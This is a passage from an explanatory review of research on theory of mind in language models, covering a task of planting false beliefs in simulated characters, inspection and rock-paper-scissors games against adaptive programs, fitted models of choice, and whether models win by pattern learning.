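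Ackerman overstates the result in saying that models older than GPT-5 failed every task when they couldn't reason, since GPT-4o scored 90% on whether B knew the contents. The claim is true of the seven weakest models in the follow-up experiments, and the list of beliefs didn't help most of them. They answered 86% of the questions about B's knowledge correctly but couldn't use the information to make a choice, even when it was spelled out. The stronger models seem to have trouble keeping track of the beliefs in a form they can use.

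### Putting a belief into someone's head

In June 2026, *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, by Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, reversed the usual test. Models had to make a person hold a given belief by moving people and objects between rooms. In one task, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria and the laptop in reception, with Olivia believing the laptop is in the break room. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception.

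The researchers combined 120 goals with five settings, such as a hospital and a hotel, to make 600 tasks. They tested six models, and 40 people did 15 tasks each. Every task also had a question version. A program wrote a story that achieved the goal, and the model had to answer every question about the resulting facts and beliefs. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| | All questions right | Goal achieved |
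|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | not tested | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Four models did about equally well on the questions, but their success in achieving the goals ranged from 34% to 80%. Gemini had the highest question score but was the least successful at achieving the goals.

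GPT-5's success on one version of a task was barely related to its success on the other. It achieved 74 goals whose questions it got wrong, and answered the questions correctly for 62 goals it failed to achieve. It failed both versions of 28 tasks, and about 21 would be expected if the results were unrelated. Slater and colleagues can't explain this, but suggest that training models as agents may have made them better at tasks where they have to act. Acting may also be easier because the model can choose a simple route to the goal, whereas the questions are about a story it didn't choose.

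GPT-5's 25-point lead over people is less certain than it looks. People dragged pictures around a screen while the models worked in text, and the researchers had switched to pictures because people did surprisingly badly in a text-only pilot. The researchers also excluded anyone who couldn't pass two practice tasks. The characters in the test go wherever they are sent and believe only what they have seen, which makes them much easier to manage than real people.

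When the goals involved only true beliefs, GPT-5 scored within two points of people, and Claude 3 Haiku did as well as GPT-5. A model may be able to achieve most of these goals just by letting everyone watch, so, like true-belief stories, they are a poor test of theory of mind.

### Playing against someone who adapts

Sohail and colleagues used games in which the opponent also responds to the player. They compared 399 model runs of the inspection game and 1,700 of rock-paper-scissors with the results of 251 people. The people thought they were playing against another person, but the opponent was always a program.

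In the inspection game, the player is an employee who wins a round by working when the employer inspects or shirking when the employer doesn't. A program plays the employer. It tracks how often the employee works, uses its own past choices to estimate what the employee expects it to do next, and adds some randomness. If the employee nearly always shirks, the employer will inspect in most rounds.

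The table shows the average payoff as a percentage of the maximum. Tossing a coin each round would earn 50% on average, whatever the employer did.

| Player | Standard prompt | Asked to predict the employer first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.5% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 53.3% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.1% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4% | 44.8% |

GPT-5 and people did not differ significantly, though the data are consistent with people leading by up to about half a standard deviation. Under the standard prompt, the other three models did much worse than a coin flip would have, because they were predictable. DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%.

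Asking for a prediction first raised all three models' payoffs by 14 to 19 points, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse. DeepSeek seems to have benefited mainly because predicting stopped it from making the same choice every time.

Sohail and colleagues varied how deeply the opponent reasoned in rock-paper-scissors. A level-0 opponent mostly follows its own habits. A level-1 opponent expects the player to follow habit and picks the move that beats it. A level-2 opponent expects the player to reason at level 1, and so on. To win, the player should reason exactly one level deeper than the opponent. For example, a level-1 opponent will tend to play paper against a player who often chooses rock, so the player should switch to scissors. The researchers replaced the move names with the letters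 J, Q and Z because models tend to favour some of the usual names.

GPT-5 beat people by about 1.6 standard deviations and had the highest payoff against all three opponents. DeepSeek, the only other model in this game, did worse than people. With each extra level of reasoning by the opponent, payoffs per round fell by 0.03 points for people and 0.23 for DeepSeek, but rose by 0.06 for GPT-5. Asking DeepSeek for a prediction halved its decline but didn't significantly change its overall payoff. So a prompt that helps a lot in one game may do little in another.

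Performance differed widely between makers and between models from the same maker. Sohail and colleagues think size may be part of the reason, but OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models. GPT-5 was also the only model in the study that reasons by default, and GPT-4.1's 18-point gain from a single added question suggests that reasoning matters a lot. People also had to remember the last ten rounds, while the models had them listed in their prompts.

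### Estimating how deeply a player reasons

A payoff doesn't show how a player chose, so Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models of choice to each group's moves. In the simplest learning model for the inspection game, the player repeats whatever has paid off and ignores the employer. In "fictitious play", the player keeps track of how often the employer inspects. In "influence play", the player also allows for the employer's reaction to the player's own choices. The player's estimate of the chance that the employer won't inspect changes after each round as follows:

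new estimate = old estimate + η × (employer's choice − old estimate) + κ × (own choice − what the employer expected)

The employer's choice counts as 1 for not inspecting and 0 for inspecting, and the player's as 1 for working and 0 for shirking. The researchers estimate η and κ from the player's moves. Suppose the old estimate is 0.6, η is 0.3 and κ is 0.1. The employer inspects, which lowers the estimate by 0.18, to 0.42. But the player worked, though the employer had put the chance of that at only 0.2. The employer will now be a little less inclined to inspect, so the estimate rises by 0.08, to 0.50. If κ is 0, the player ignores this reaction, and influence play becomes fictitious play.

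Influence play fitted the choices of people and GPT-5 best. When the other models made predictions before choosing, influence play also fitted GPT-4.1 and Gemini best, while fictitious play fitted DeepSeek best. Without predictions, the simple reward learner fitted GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek best, and none of the learning models described Gemini's choices better than a fixed chance of working each round.

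The best model in a set can still be a poor one, so the researchers also simulated new games from each winner. For people, the simulated games reproduced how often they worked, how often they switched and how much they earned. For GPT-5, the simulations matched how often it worked and how much it earned, but the simulated player switched in 43% of rounds, compared with GPT-5's actual 53%. The reward learner failed completely for DeepSeek, working in 66% of simulated rounds when DeepSeek almost never worked.

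In rock-paper-scissors, the researchers estimated round by round which level each player was reasoning at. GPT-5 was most often at the right level against all three opponents. People and DeepSeek clearly managed this only against the level-0 opponent. The estimates exclude the 45% of rounds in which no level stood out. Within each group, players who were more often at the right level did not earn significantly more, which weakens the claim that the estimates capture what wins the game.

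### Could a model win by learning patterns?

In the experiments by Riemer and colleagues, a simple program that counted moves and recorded which replies worked well did better than most of the language models, although it did not model its opponent's beliefs. Language models are very good at continuing sequences, so they could win a repeated game in a similar way.

The models fitted to GPT-5's choices in the inspection game are strong evidence against three simple versions of this explanation. GPT-5 didn't just work at a fixed rate, because its choices depended on what had happened earlier. It also didn't just repeat choices that had been rewarded, or respond only to how often the employer had inspected.

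But κ can't show why a player takes its own last move into account. A player may reason that the employer saw it work and will now expect more work, or it may have noticed in the list of past rounds that inspections are rarer after it works. Both players would make similar choices, so influence play would fit both. None of the candidate models for the inspection game was a general pattern learner of the second kind, so the comparison couldn't have shown that one fits better. GPT-5 also switched more often than its best-fitting model predicts, which suggests that it was doing something the candidates leave out.

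GPT-5 scored higher against opponents that reasoned through more levels, but this doesn't establish whether it was reasoning about their beliefs either. Such reasoning should be harder with more levels to work through. Perhaps these opponents' moves followed more regularly from the recent rounds, which would help a model that only learns patterns as much as one that reasons about beliefs.

One could distinguish between the two explanations by telling the player halfway through that the employer can no longer see the player's choices. A player with a coherent causal model of the employer, which Muchovej and colleagues require for theory of mind, should immediately stop expecting the employer to react, whereas a pattern learner would need several rounds to find out that the pattern no longer held.
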